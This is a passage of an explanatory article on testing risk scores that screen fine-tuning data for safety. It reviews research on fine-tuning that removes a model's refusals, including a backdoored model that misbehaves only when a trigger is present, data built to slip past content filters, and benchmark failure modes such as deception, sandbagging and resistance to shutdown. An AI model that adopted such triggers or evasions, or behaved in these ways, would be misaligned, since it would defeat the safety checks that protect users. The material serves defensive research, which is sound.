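# Validating Risk Scores That Screen Fine-Tuning Data Before Training

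## Fine-tuning services and the scores that screen their data

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Several companies sell this as a service: a customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses that copy over the internet. The extra training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so some companies screen the uploaded data and reject some of it before training. One tool for this is a data risk score, a numerical estimate, computed before training, of how likely an example or a whole dataset is to make the trained model less safe. A gate is a rule that uses such a score to accept a customer's request, refuse it, filter the data or send the case for review.

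Screening can let through data that produces a dangerous model or turn away a customer who did nothing wrong, and only testing can show how often it makes each mistake. Medical statisticians have done this kind of testing for decades on clinical prediction models, which are formulas that turn a patient's age, history and test results into a probability of, for example, a stroke in the next ten years. They have worked out what evidence such a formula needs before a doctor should act on it. It is less clear how much of that evidence a score for training data needs, and more than one answer is defensible.

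### How a fine-tuning service works

A fine-tuning job is one customer's request to train a given model on a given dataset with given settings. Each line of the dataset file holds one conversation, usually made up of a standing instruction to the model (the system prompt), a user's message, and the answer the customer wants the model to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. Google Cloud has allowed up to ten million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models, far more than any human reviewer could read. The customer also picks a base model and a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data (epochs) and the size of each adjustment (the learning rate). The company then trains the model on its own machines. If the model is closed, the customer never sees the trained model itself and gets only an address for sending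 it requests.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the desired answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, user's message and desired answer in example i. Nothing in the expression refers to safety. A model's habit of refusing sits in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and training moves them wherever the examples push.

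In a log that one OpenAI customer posted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, file validation took seven seconds and training took 47 minutes. OpenAI began testing the new model against its usage policies only after training had finished. Screening data is appealing largely because checking a file is quick and cheap, while testing a model requires a training run that somebody has to pay for. Microsoft promises in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* not to charge customers for a run whose model fails the test, so it bears the cost of those runs itself.

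### The finding of 2023

The case for screening rests largely on experiments by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, and fine-tuned Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. To measure how harmful the models became, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that received a 5.

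One set of experiments used training data that paired harmful instructions with harmful answers. Another used popular datasets that developers train on to make models more helpful: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
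| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the team used each dataset's own system prompt. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five training steps on Llama-2. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had become more compliant in general rather than memorising particular harmful answers.

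Safety degradation is a rise, after fine-tuning, in how often a model complies with harmful requests or shows another defined failure. Most later studies measure it by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The harmfulness rate is stricter because it counts only answers given the worst grade.

Both models are now old, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact percentages, which are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Harmful data did the most damage, but ordinary data used without ill intent also did some in every case the team tried. On Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) generally increased the damage, while more epochs did not necessarily do so. The same file can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how a customer trains on it.

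### Who offers fine-tuning now, and what they check

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (January 2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI is now phasing it out. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create no new jobs from 6 January 2027, but the models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. According to Databricks' *Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)*, Databricks scheduled its own managed product for removal on 14 August 2026 and now directs customers to a more general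 environment for training models.

Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the general release of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. The service also covers models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Microsoft has the longest list of models that customers can fine-tune. As of May 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview, as well as open models from other developers.

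Microsoft also gives the fullest account of its checks. Before training, it automatically searches the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, a second system holds simulated conversations with the new model, and if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy it. Microsoft's note on safety evaluations uses the term "defect rate" for such a rate, defined as the share of test cases that exceed a severity threshold. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft does not store training data in connection with the evaluation and records only whether the model is deployable. This protects privacy but leaves little evidence for later comparing the data check's predictions with the trained models' behavior.

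That description names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The guide that covers the newer models mentions in passing that when a customer pauses a job, Microsoft makes the partly trained version available for deployment only after safety evaluations. So at least the test after training seems to apply to the newer models too.

OpenAI tests each finished model in thirteen categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and propaganda. Each category has its own pass threshold, and a model that fails too many test examples in any one of them stays blocked. OpenAI's guide describes no check before training, but one customer reports one in *Fine-tuning blocked*, an undated forum post. According to the error message quoted there, OpenAI's moderation system stopped a file for containing too many examples that violate its usage policies, or for attempting to create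 outputs that do. The customer reports that OpenAI's public moderation model flagged none of the entries, even at a very low threshold, and that the same file had trained without trouble on GPT-3.5. If this one account is accurate, OpenAI screens training files with something other than its public filter, or applies that filter differently for newer models. The test after training can also change. Another customer found that a dataset that had once passed began to fail (*Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*).

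Google has published less about safety checks on fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation of quality, such as fluency, but no safety check of either the data or the tuned model. Google may well run checks that it does not describe there. Google Cloud does document how it monitors use. Automated classifiers check for violations of its policies, the company may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and it can suspend customers for severe or repeated abuse.

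Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI discloses its thresholds in these documents, or reports how many harmless jobs they stop and how many harmful ones they miss. Customers whose jobs fail and outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the check worked well.

Testing the finished model is the more direct check, but a determined customer can defeat it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when certain words appeared in the prompt. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the test instructions and 63.3% on the same instructions with those words added. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) identifies the worst combination as a dataset that looks innocuous and a model that looks benign under evaluation.

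### Harmful text and harmful training

Microsoft checks training data with a content filter, which classifies a text as harmful or harmless by what it contains. A data risk score instead predicts what a model will do after training on the text. The two will often agree, since harmful answers tend to teach a model to give harmful answers. But the filter can also flag text that wouldn't make a model behave harmfully, or pass text that would.

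Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that failed because the data contained violent text. The customer's organisation needed violent examples to train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. Training on this harmful content may well have been harmless, but the job never ran, so nobody could check.

Alpaca and Dolly, by contrast, have innocent content, yet training on them raised the harmfulness rate of both models that Qi and colleagues tested. A better content filter would not help much with this, but it could catch more openly harmful data. Of the harmful answers in the team's hundred examples, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21%, Perspective (another moderation tool) 17% and Detoxify (an open-source one) 27%, while the screening built into OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged nothing. GPT-4, given the usage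 policy and asked to grade the same examples, flagged every one, so detecting explicit harm looks like a solvable problem. However, the team also showed that an attacker can write data with no openly harmful content that passes all of these filters, including GPT-4, and still removes most of a model's refusals.

In another of their experiments, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hundred harmful examples alone gave a harmfulness rate of 91.8%. When the team mixed in a hundred examples of a model refusing harmful requests, the rate was 23.0%. A filter that scores each example separately would give the harmful hundred the same scores in both cases. The risk depends on the whole fine-tuning job, so a score built only from individual examples misses part of the risk it is meant to predict.

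Training can also cause damage that is less obvious than lost refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on data with a narrow flaw misbehaves broadly afterwards. The data gives a content filter little sign of this risk, because the flaw and the later misbehaviour may concern quite different subjects.

### The basic measures

A small example with invented numbers can define the measures used to judge scores. Suppose a company receives 100 fine-tuning jobs. Before training, a score gives 20 of them a 40% chance each of turning out badly and the other 80 a 2.5% chance each. The gate flags the 20 higher-risk jobs. The company runs all 100 jobs anyway, tests every resulting model, and finds that 10 turned out badly by a fixed definition.

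| | Flagged (score 40%) | Passed (score 2.5%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out badly | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of jobs in a stated population that end in the failure being predicted. Here it is 10%. A service open to anyone with a credit card may have a very different base rate from one that deals only with vetted firms.

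Sensitivity is the share of bad jobs that the gate flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags, 12 of 90, or about 13%. This rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are mistaken, which is 12 of 20, or 60%. The gap between the two figures widens as bad jobs become rarer. If only 1 job in 100 were bad, and sensitivity and the false positive rate stayed the same, about 94% of the flags would be mistaken.

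Discrimination is how well the score ranks jobs that fail above jobs that do not. Unlike sensitivity and the false positive rate, it does not depend on the gate's threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one bad job and one harmless job. The bad job scores higher in 624 of them and ties in 252, so the AUROC is (624 + 126) / 900, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

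A score is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The score in the example is perfectly calibrated because 8 of the 20 jobs scored at 40% turned out badly, as did 2 of the 80 scored at 2.5%. If the same two groups had been scored at 90% and 20%, the order of the jobs, the AUROC and the list of flagged jobs would be the same, but anyone who took the scores at face value would badly overestimate the danger.

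The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a bad job and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. The well-calibrated score gets 0.068 and the inflated one gets 0.142, although they rank the jobs equally well. Giving every job the same 10% probability gets 0.090, so by this measure the inflated score does worse than not ranking the jobs at all.

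### Three views of what a score must do

Whether the inflated score is good enough to use depends on what a company needs it for. One view is that a score only has to rank the data correctly, because a company can then remove or review the worst of it even if the values themselves are wrong. Another is that a score should give the probability of a defined failure, because a company cannot weigh wrongly blocking a customer against training a dangerous model without knowing how likely the danger is. A third is that no score computed from the data is enough, and that only tests of the trained model can show whether it is dangerous.

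## First view: a score only has to rank the data correctly

To drop the riskiest fifth of a dataset, a company only needs to know which examples belong in that fifth, not how risky each one is. If the scores change but keep their order, as when they are all doubled, the company still drops the same examples. By this standard, the inflated score in the invented example above is as good as the calibrated one.

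Most researchers who build scores for training data assume that a score only has to rank the data correctly. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) state this openly in *Follow the Gradient*. They use their score only to rank examples for removal, so they "do not need calibrated influence estimates".

Computing a ranking takes only a model, the data and some reference examples, whereas checking a probability takes many finished training runs with known outcomes. Mistakes about single examples also do little harm. Reddy and colleagues dropped a random fifth of a dataset of 939,343 examples, as a worthless score would, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The model solved 68.3% of the problems in a maths test, against 68.5% after training on everything, and its results on five other tests of ability changed by less than two percentage points. Wrongly dropping an example therefore does far less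 harm than wrongly refusing a customer's whole job, and a company has little reason to work out exact probabilities before it filters.

### Similarity to harmful examples

The approach goes back to He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who wanted to find the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that caused the damage Qi and colleagues had measured. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, they judged examples by their effect on the model rather than by their text. Training on an example changes the weights in a particular direction, which the gradient describes. If that change also makes harmful answers more likely, the example is suspect, even if its text looks harmless.

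Write g(z) for the gradient of the training loss on example z, where a lower loss means that the model finds the desired answer more probable. After one small training step on z, with learning rate η, the loss on some other example z′ falls by roughly

η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. If z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large value means training on z also makes that harmful answer more likely.

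He and colleagues took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a safe one. They averaged the gradients of the harmful pairs and of the safe pairs, and scored every training example by

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

They counted only the first ten tokens (word fragments) of each answer, since these often show whether a model is refusing. Another version used less computation by skipping gradients. It compared the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, with its activations on the harmful examples.

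Llama-2-7B-Chat originally gave a fully harmful answer to none of 520 test requests. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest gradient scores, it did so for 66.5% of them. The rate was 71.0% with the activation version's top 100 and 13.0% with a random 100. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the highest-scoring harmless examples did about as much damage.

The ranking depended heavily on subtracting the similarity to safe examples. When He and colleagues left that term out, the bottom 100 Alpaca examples did slightly more damage (53.1%) than the top 100 (46.6%). With the term included, the bottom 100 gave 3.8%. The activation version, which had no such term, also ranked one dataset backwards. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, its top 100 gave 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%, while the gradient score ranked the two ends correctly. A company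 that had checked the activation version only on Alpaca would have had good reason to trust it, and could not have detected the reversal from the GSM8K scores alone.

### What the right order would be

Calling a ranking correct assumes that each example has some true amount of harm for the ranking to match. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, define it by leaving the example out. Train the model on the whole dataset, train it again without example x, and compare:

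harm(x) = E[safety without x] − E[safety with x]

Here E means an average over the random variation between training runs. A positive value means that the model would be safer without x.

Measuring this directly would take extra training runs for every example. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a small learning rate η, the harm is approximately η times the inner product between the example's gradient and the gradient of a safety measure, averaged over training. They simplify this by computing both gradients only once, on the original model. Their safety measure is how strongly the model prefers "I" (as in "I cannot") to "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a single harmful question. Changing the question makes little difference, as scores from one question had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others.

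Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this definition works only while the model is not yet saturated with harmful data. If a model has already stopped refusing harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so each of the 100 looks nearly harmless by this test. Scoring the examples on the original model avoids this problem, because that model has not yet learned from any of them.

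In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use activations, as He's lower-compute version did, but start from a more specific idea of what goes wrong. (Their method is unrelated to a consensus-subspace method of the same name that other researchers published in July 2026.) They found that after ordinary fine-tuning a model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but was more likely to comply with requests of any kind. Their score therefore measures how far an example pushes the model towards compliance.

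To find that direction, Zhang and colleagues take 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtract the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. They do this at the layer that best separates complying from refusing. An example scores high if its desired answer lies much further along this direction than the model's own answer would. Generating the model's own answer for every example would be slow, so they use the activations at the end of the prompt instead. Ranking 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with three and a half hours for He's gradient score.

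The score ranked the Dolly examples very well at both ends. Llama-3-8B complied with 91.0% of the requests in one test set after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, and with 2.0% after training on the 1,000 lowest. The original model complied with 12.75%, so training on the low-scoring examples made it safer.

### Testing the whole order

Tests on the top and bottom of a dataset leave out the examples in between, where a company that removes a fifth of its data would set its cutoff. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the full range. Its score, SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation), is also based on changes in the model's weights.

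They fine-tune with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's large weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each of them. Before scoring anything, they establish two reference directions. For the danger direction, they fine-tune the model on 3,000 harmful examples and subtract the original weights from the new ones. For the safety direction, they train it on a dataset of 10,000 human preferences between safer and less safe answers, and subtract in the same way. Scoring an example z then takes four steps:

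1. Take one training step on z alone and record the change it makes to each weight matrix.
2. Scale each change to length one and project it onto the danger direction and the safety direction for that matrix. Each projection is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the change points along that direction.
3. Subtract the safety projection from the danger projection.
4. Add up the differences over all the matrices.

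As a formula,

SQSD(z) = Σₘ ( ⟨uₘ(z), dₘ⟩ − ⟨uₘ(z), sₘ⟩ )

where m runs over the matrices, uₘ(z) is the scaled change, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions, also scaled to length one. The result is a sum of differences between angles (strictly, their cosines). It has no natural unit, and nobody could read a probability off it.

Wang and colleagues sorted the examples by score into five groups of 1,000, trained a separate copy of the model on each group, and measured each copy's ASR. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the ASRs from the riskiest group to the safest were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. They repeated this for three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, and the ASR fell at every step in 10 of the 12 settings. Five groups would fall into perfect order by luck only once in 120 tries, so this is strong evidence that the score measures a real difference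 between examples. One of the two exceptions was trivial, since every group but the riskiest had an ASR of 2% or less.

The result is somewhat weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, on each of two other sets of harmful requests, the order held in 9 of 12 settings, by a count from the paper's reported figures. In one of the failures, the middle group of Alpaca gave an ASR of 76.0%, higher than the riskiest group's 70.0%. Second, Wang and colleagues chose some of the starting weights for the training step in the first part of the procedure partly by the results that the test was supposed to check. SQSD works poorly where small changes in the weights hardly affect safety, so they start from altered versions of the model where safety is sensitive to such changes. They normally took the most sensitive version, but in three of the twelve settings they used a lower-ranked one. They explain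 that they sometimes did this when the first choice did not consistently predict the damage. A company scoring a new customer's data would not have those results when choosing its starting weights.

Both the scaling and the subtraction improved the ranking. Without the scaling, short answers got the highest scores because they produce large updates, and the group scored as riskiest had an ASR of only 13.1%, against 41.3% for the middle group. Without the subtraction, the danger direction alone still separated the top and bottom groups well but put the groups between them in the wrong order.

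Rival scores ranked the groups much less accurately, and the same score could be excellent in one setting and useless in another. The table gives the ASR of the top group minus that of the bottom group, in percentage points. A good score has a large positive gap, and a negative gap means the supposedly safe examples did more damage. LARF compares each example's activations with those of safe and unsafe examples at a layer chosen for its effect on refusals. Self-Inf-N flags examples with unusually large gradients. The reward model grades the text of each example for safety.

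| Score | Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (one danger direction) | 68.7 | 47.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 44.9 | 29.8 |
| LARF | 83.1 | 11.8 | 50.2 | 59.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| He's gradient score | −12.2 | −3.5 | 39.6 | 6.4 | 10.5 | −0.7 |
| Self-Inf-N | 27.5 | −22.9 | −4.7 | 38.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
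| Reward model | 54.4 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 44.4 | 18.2 |

LARF beat every other score on Qwen3-8B with Dolly but failed completely on Llama-2 with the same data. The reward model did surprisingly well. It looks only at the text, which is supposed to be the weakness of content filters, yet its average gap of 43.8 points is close to SQSD's 49.9. Some of the danger in these "benign" datasets is apparently visible in the text. For example, one of the Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues' score ranked as high-risk explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school.

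Text graders are less reliable in the rest of the order. The reward model's five groups were in perfect order in only one of the six settings. Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. The 1,000 examples ranked most dangerous gave Llama-3-8B an ASR of 82.5%, compared with 37.0% for a random 1,000. But the 1,000 ranked safest gave 66.75%, also well above the random set.

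### One ranking on several models

A company with many base models would save work if a ranking computed with one model also held for the others. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking data with one model and training another on the five groups. The next table gives the ASRs, in per cent, for Dolly data ranked with Qwen3-8B. The first row repeats the result for Qwen3-8B itself.

| Model trained | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
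|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.1 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, training all weights | 10.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The order held every time except for one tie. It also held when Llama-3.1-8B ranked Alpaca for Qwen3-8B. This is the best evidence for the view that only order matters. The amount of damage varied greatly between models, so any probability fitted to Qwen3-8B would have been badly wrong for the others, but the ranking was still usable.

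The same table also has the best evidence against relying on order alone. Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 28.0% after fine-tuning on the safest group in the ranking, nearly the same as the 28.9% for Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning on the riskiest group.

Much of the drop in the last row probably comes from the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues set ten times lower for training all the weights than for LoRA. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B and Dolly, lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 reduced the riskiest group's ASR to 13.9%. A job's training settings can evidently matter as much as its data's rank.

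### Filtering a million examples

Groups of 1,000 examples are small compared with the datasets that developers use to train general-purpose assistants. Reddy and colleagues built a faster gradient score, SimpleLoRIF, to handle datasets that large. It uses a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, computes gradients only for the last four blocks, and compresses the result from 1,024 numbers per layer to 64. Scoring all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular open dataset for fine-tuning, took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

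An example's score is its gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers, which the researchers sorted into clusters. They removed the highest-scoring 20% (about 188,000 examples) and released the rest as SafeTulu. They then trained four models on the full and the filtered data, with three runs of each. They attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply. The figures are average attack success rates (ASRs).

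| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random fifth removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The "up to 22%" fall that Reddy and colleagues report for the three small models is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0%. SafeTulu also took 3 to 7 points off the success rate of an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. Reddy and colleagues' version of He's score had little effect on three of the models and about the same effect as random removal on the fourth.

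These gains are real but modest, and much smaller than the gaps between the top and bottom groups in the earlier tests. This is expected because removing a fifth of a dataset leaves four fifths that can still do damage. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on SafeTulu, 37% of the attacks on it still succeeded. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how the company intends to use the model, and the company can't decide that from the ranking.

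Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can separate 6,000 examples of insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, from 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They measured the similarity between each example's gradient and the gradients of harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Using models that had already become misaligned through training on insecure code, they got an AUROC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. With the original models, the figures were 0.552 and 0.431, which is close to or below chance. A gate has to work before training, so this experiment gives almost no support for using gradients to prevent misalignment, although it does support using them to trace misalignment back to its source.

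The scores also differ in which harmless examples they rank as dangerous. He and colleagues found mostly lists and maths among their top examples, and when they rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, the ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Zhang and colleagues' riskiest examples were mostly long answers to open questions. In Tulu 3, SimpleLoRIF tended to rank simple coding tasks, arithmetic told as a story and failed attempts to run code as risky, though Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive. Each score may detect a different part of the problem, and a filter can reduce the ASR without detecting all of it. But without an agreed account of what makes a harmless example risky, it is hard to predict which new dataset a ranking will fail on.

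### Where to cut

A ranking does not determine how much data to remove. When Reddy and colleagues removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the data for Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR fell from 38.0% to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3%, but removing 40% raised it to 39.0%. They suggest that past 20% the filter starts to remove data that supports safety. Some of that data seems to be lost even at 20%, where SimpleLoRIF removed 39% of the WildJailbreak subset, including plain refusals of harmful requests. Since SimpleLoRIF measures similarity to unsafe answers only, it may have the same weakness that He and colleagues found when they dropped the safe examples from their own score. Finding that 20% was a good choice took several training runs, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage to suit another dataset.

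Hu and colleagues choose a cut-off for each dataset based on its scores. They fit both a single bell curve and a mixture of two to the scores. If the mixture fits much better, they treat the dataset as two populations and cut between them. Otherwise they cut at the mean plus two standard deviations, which would remove a little over 2% of the examples if the scores followed a bell curve. They then train on the remaining examples and test the model. They lower the cut-off if the model is unsafe, and raise it if the model is safe but has become bad at the customer's task.

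This worked very well when a small part of the data was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, had an ASR of 98% without a filter and 1% with one, and it summarised just as well with the filter. Hu and colleagues then varied the share of harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000. After the first cut-off, the ASR was 2% when 30% of the examples were harmful, 26% when 50% were, and 95% when 90% were. In the 90% case, a second cut reduced the ASR to 25%. This is probably because a cut-off drawn from a dataset's own scores picks out examples that are unusual in that dataset, and harmful examples are not unusual when they make up most of it.

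GradShield relies on a test of the trained model, rather than on the ranking, to catch such a case. It first trains on all the customer's data and tests the result, and it computes scores only if the model fails. It then uses the ranking to choose which examples to drop. If no cut-off produces a model that passes, the company rejects the job. Hu and colleagues assume that the test is reliable, and they set aside hidden triggers and coded messages that could defeat it.

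### Ranks within a dataset and the safety of a job

A filter that always removes the riskiest 20% of a dataset removes the same share however much of the data is harmful. It would remove 200 recipes from a dataset of 1,000 harmless ones. From a dataset of 1,000 sets of bomb-making instructions, it would leave 800. Qi and colleagues needed far fewer than 800 harmful examples to make a model comply with most harmful requests.

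Ordinary data has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% that their own score rated riskiest, and trained on the rest. The table shows some of the resulting ASRs on one set of harmful requests.

| Model and dataset | Original model | Trained on all the data | Trained on the safest 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
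| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

The filter helped in every row. For Llama-3-8B, the filter brought the Alpaca job almost back to the original model's level but left the Dolly job with an ASR of 60%. A company that saw only the ranks would have treated the two jobs identically, because in both it removed the top 2,000 examples and kept the other 8,000. It also could not have judged the jobs by dataset alone, since unfiltered Alpaca did little harm to Llama-3-8B and a great deal to the other two models.

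A company could also rank whole fine-tuning jobs instead of individual examples. If its staff can review 20 jobs a day, they only need to know which 20 are the riskiest, so the units of the score still don't matter. But the scores would have to be comparable across datasets, models and training settings, and the tests so far mostly compare examples within one dataset. Hu and colleagues found that, on a single model, examples from three harmful datasets generally scored higher than examples from two ordinary ones, so some comparison across datasets may be possible. Comparison across models looks less promising, because the same ranking's safest examples did as much damage to Llama-3.1-8B as its riskiest did to Qwen3-32B. The company would also need to combine thousands of example scores into one score for the job, which is difficult because examples can strengthen or cancel each other's effects.

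## Second view: a score should state the probability of a defined failure

To accept or refuse a whole job, a company needs to know whether the danger is large enough to justify turning a customer away. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs the company M, that wrongly refusing a harmless customer costs F, and that a job has a probability p of producing a dangerous model. Refusing is the better choice when

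p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If training a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the company should refuse any job with p above 10%. In the invented example of 100 jobs, the calibrated score was 40% for 20 jobs and 2.5% for the other 80, so the company would refuse the 20. It would turn away 12 harmless customers and train 2 dangerous models, which is as bad as 12 + 2 × 9 = 30 wrongful refusals. With the inflated scores of 90% and 20%, every job is above 10%, so the company would refuse all 100, including 90 harmless ones. Having no gate would be equally bad, because the company would train all 10 dangerous models, which is as bad as 10 × 9 = 90 wrongful refusals.

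Even a company that only wants a ranking has to estimate probabilities to choose a threshold. It can avoid refusing every customer by raising the threshold until the gate flags a sensible number of jobs, but to know what number is sensible, it has to know how often the jobs above the threshold turn out badly.

"This job has a 12% chance of failing" means little until the company says which model it will train, on which data, and what result would count as a failure. Then anyone with enough finished jobs can check whether about 12 in 100 jobs given that probability fail. Unlike ranks, probabilities also make jobs on different models comparable.

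### Defining the failure

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to produce such probabilities. It estimates how likely a given model is to become worse in a given way after fine-tuning on a given dataset. Its benchmark covers more than 5,000 combinations of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, although not every model was trained on every dataset. The failure modes include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and resistance to being shut down. They also include refusing reasonable requests, which can make a model look safer when it is judged by attack success rate.

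Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one subject. In the finance set, for example, the assistant confidently predicts prices without admitting uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the intended failure and that a safety reviewer would probably not flag. Another six contain checked questions and answers on harmless subjects such as astronomy and music theory. The remaining 16 come from two real training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, with failure examples making up 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

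To measure each failure mode, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer out of four. In one of them, a user wants to hear that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the misaligned answer enthusiastically agrees. Each model answered every question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning. A case counts as a failure only if the misaligned answers increased in both of these ways:

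1. The rise is statistically significant. The team compares each question's rate before and after training with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls. The p-value must be below 0.05.
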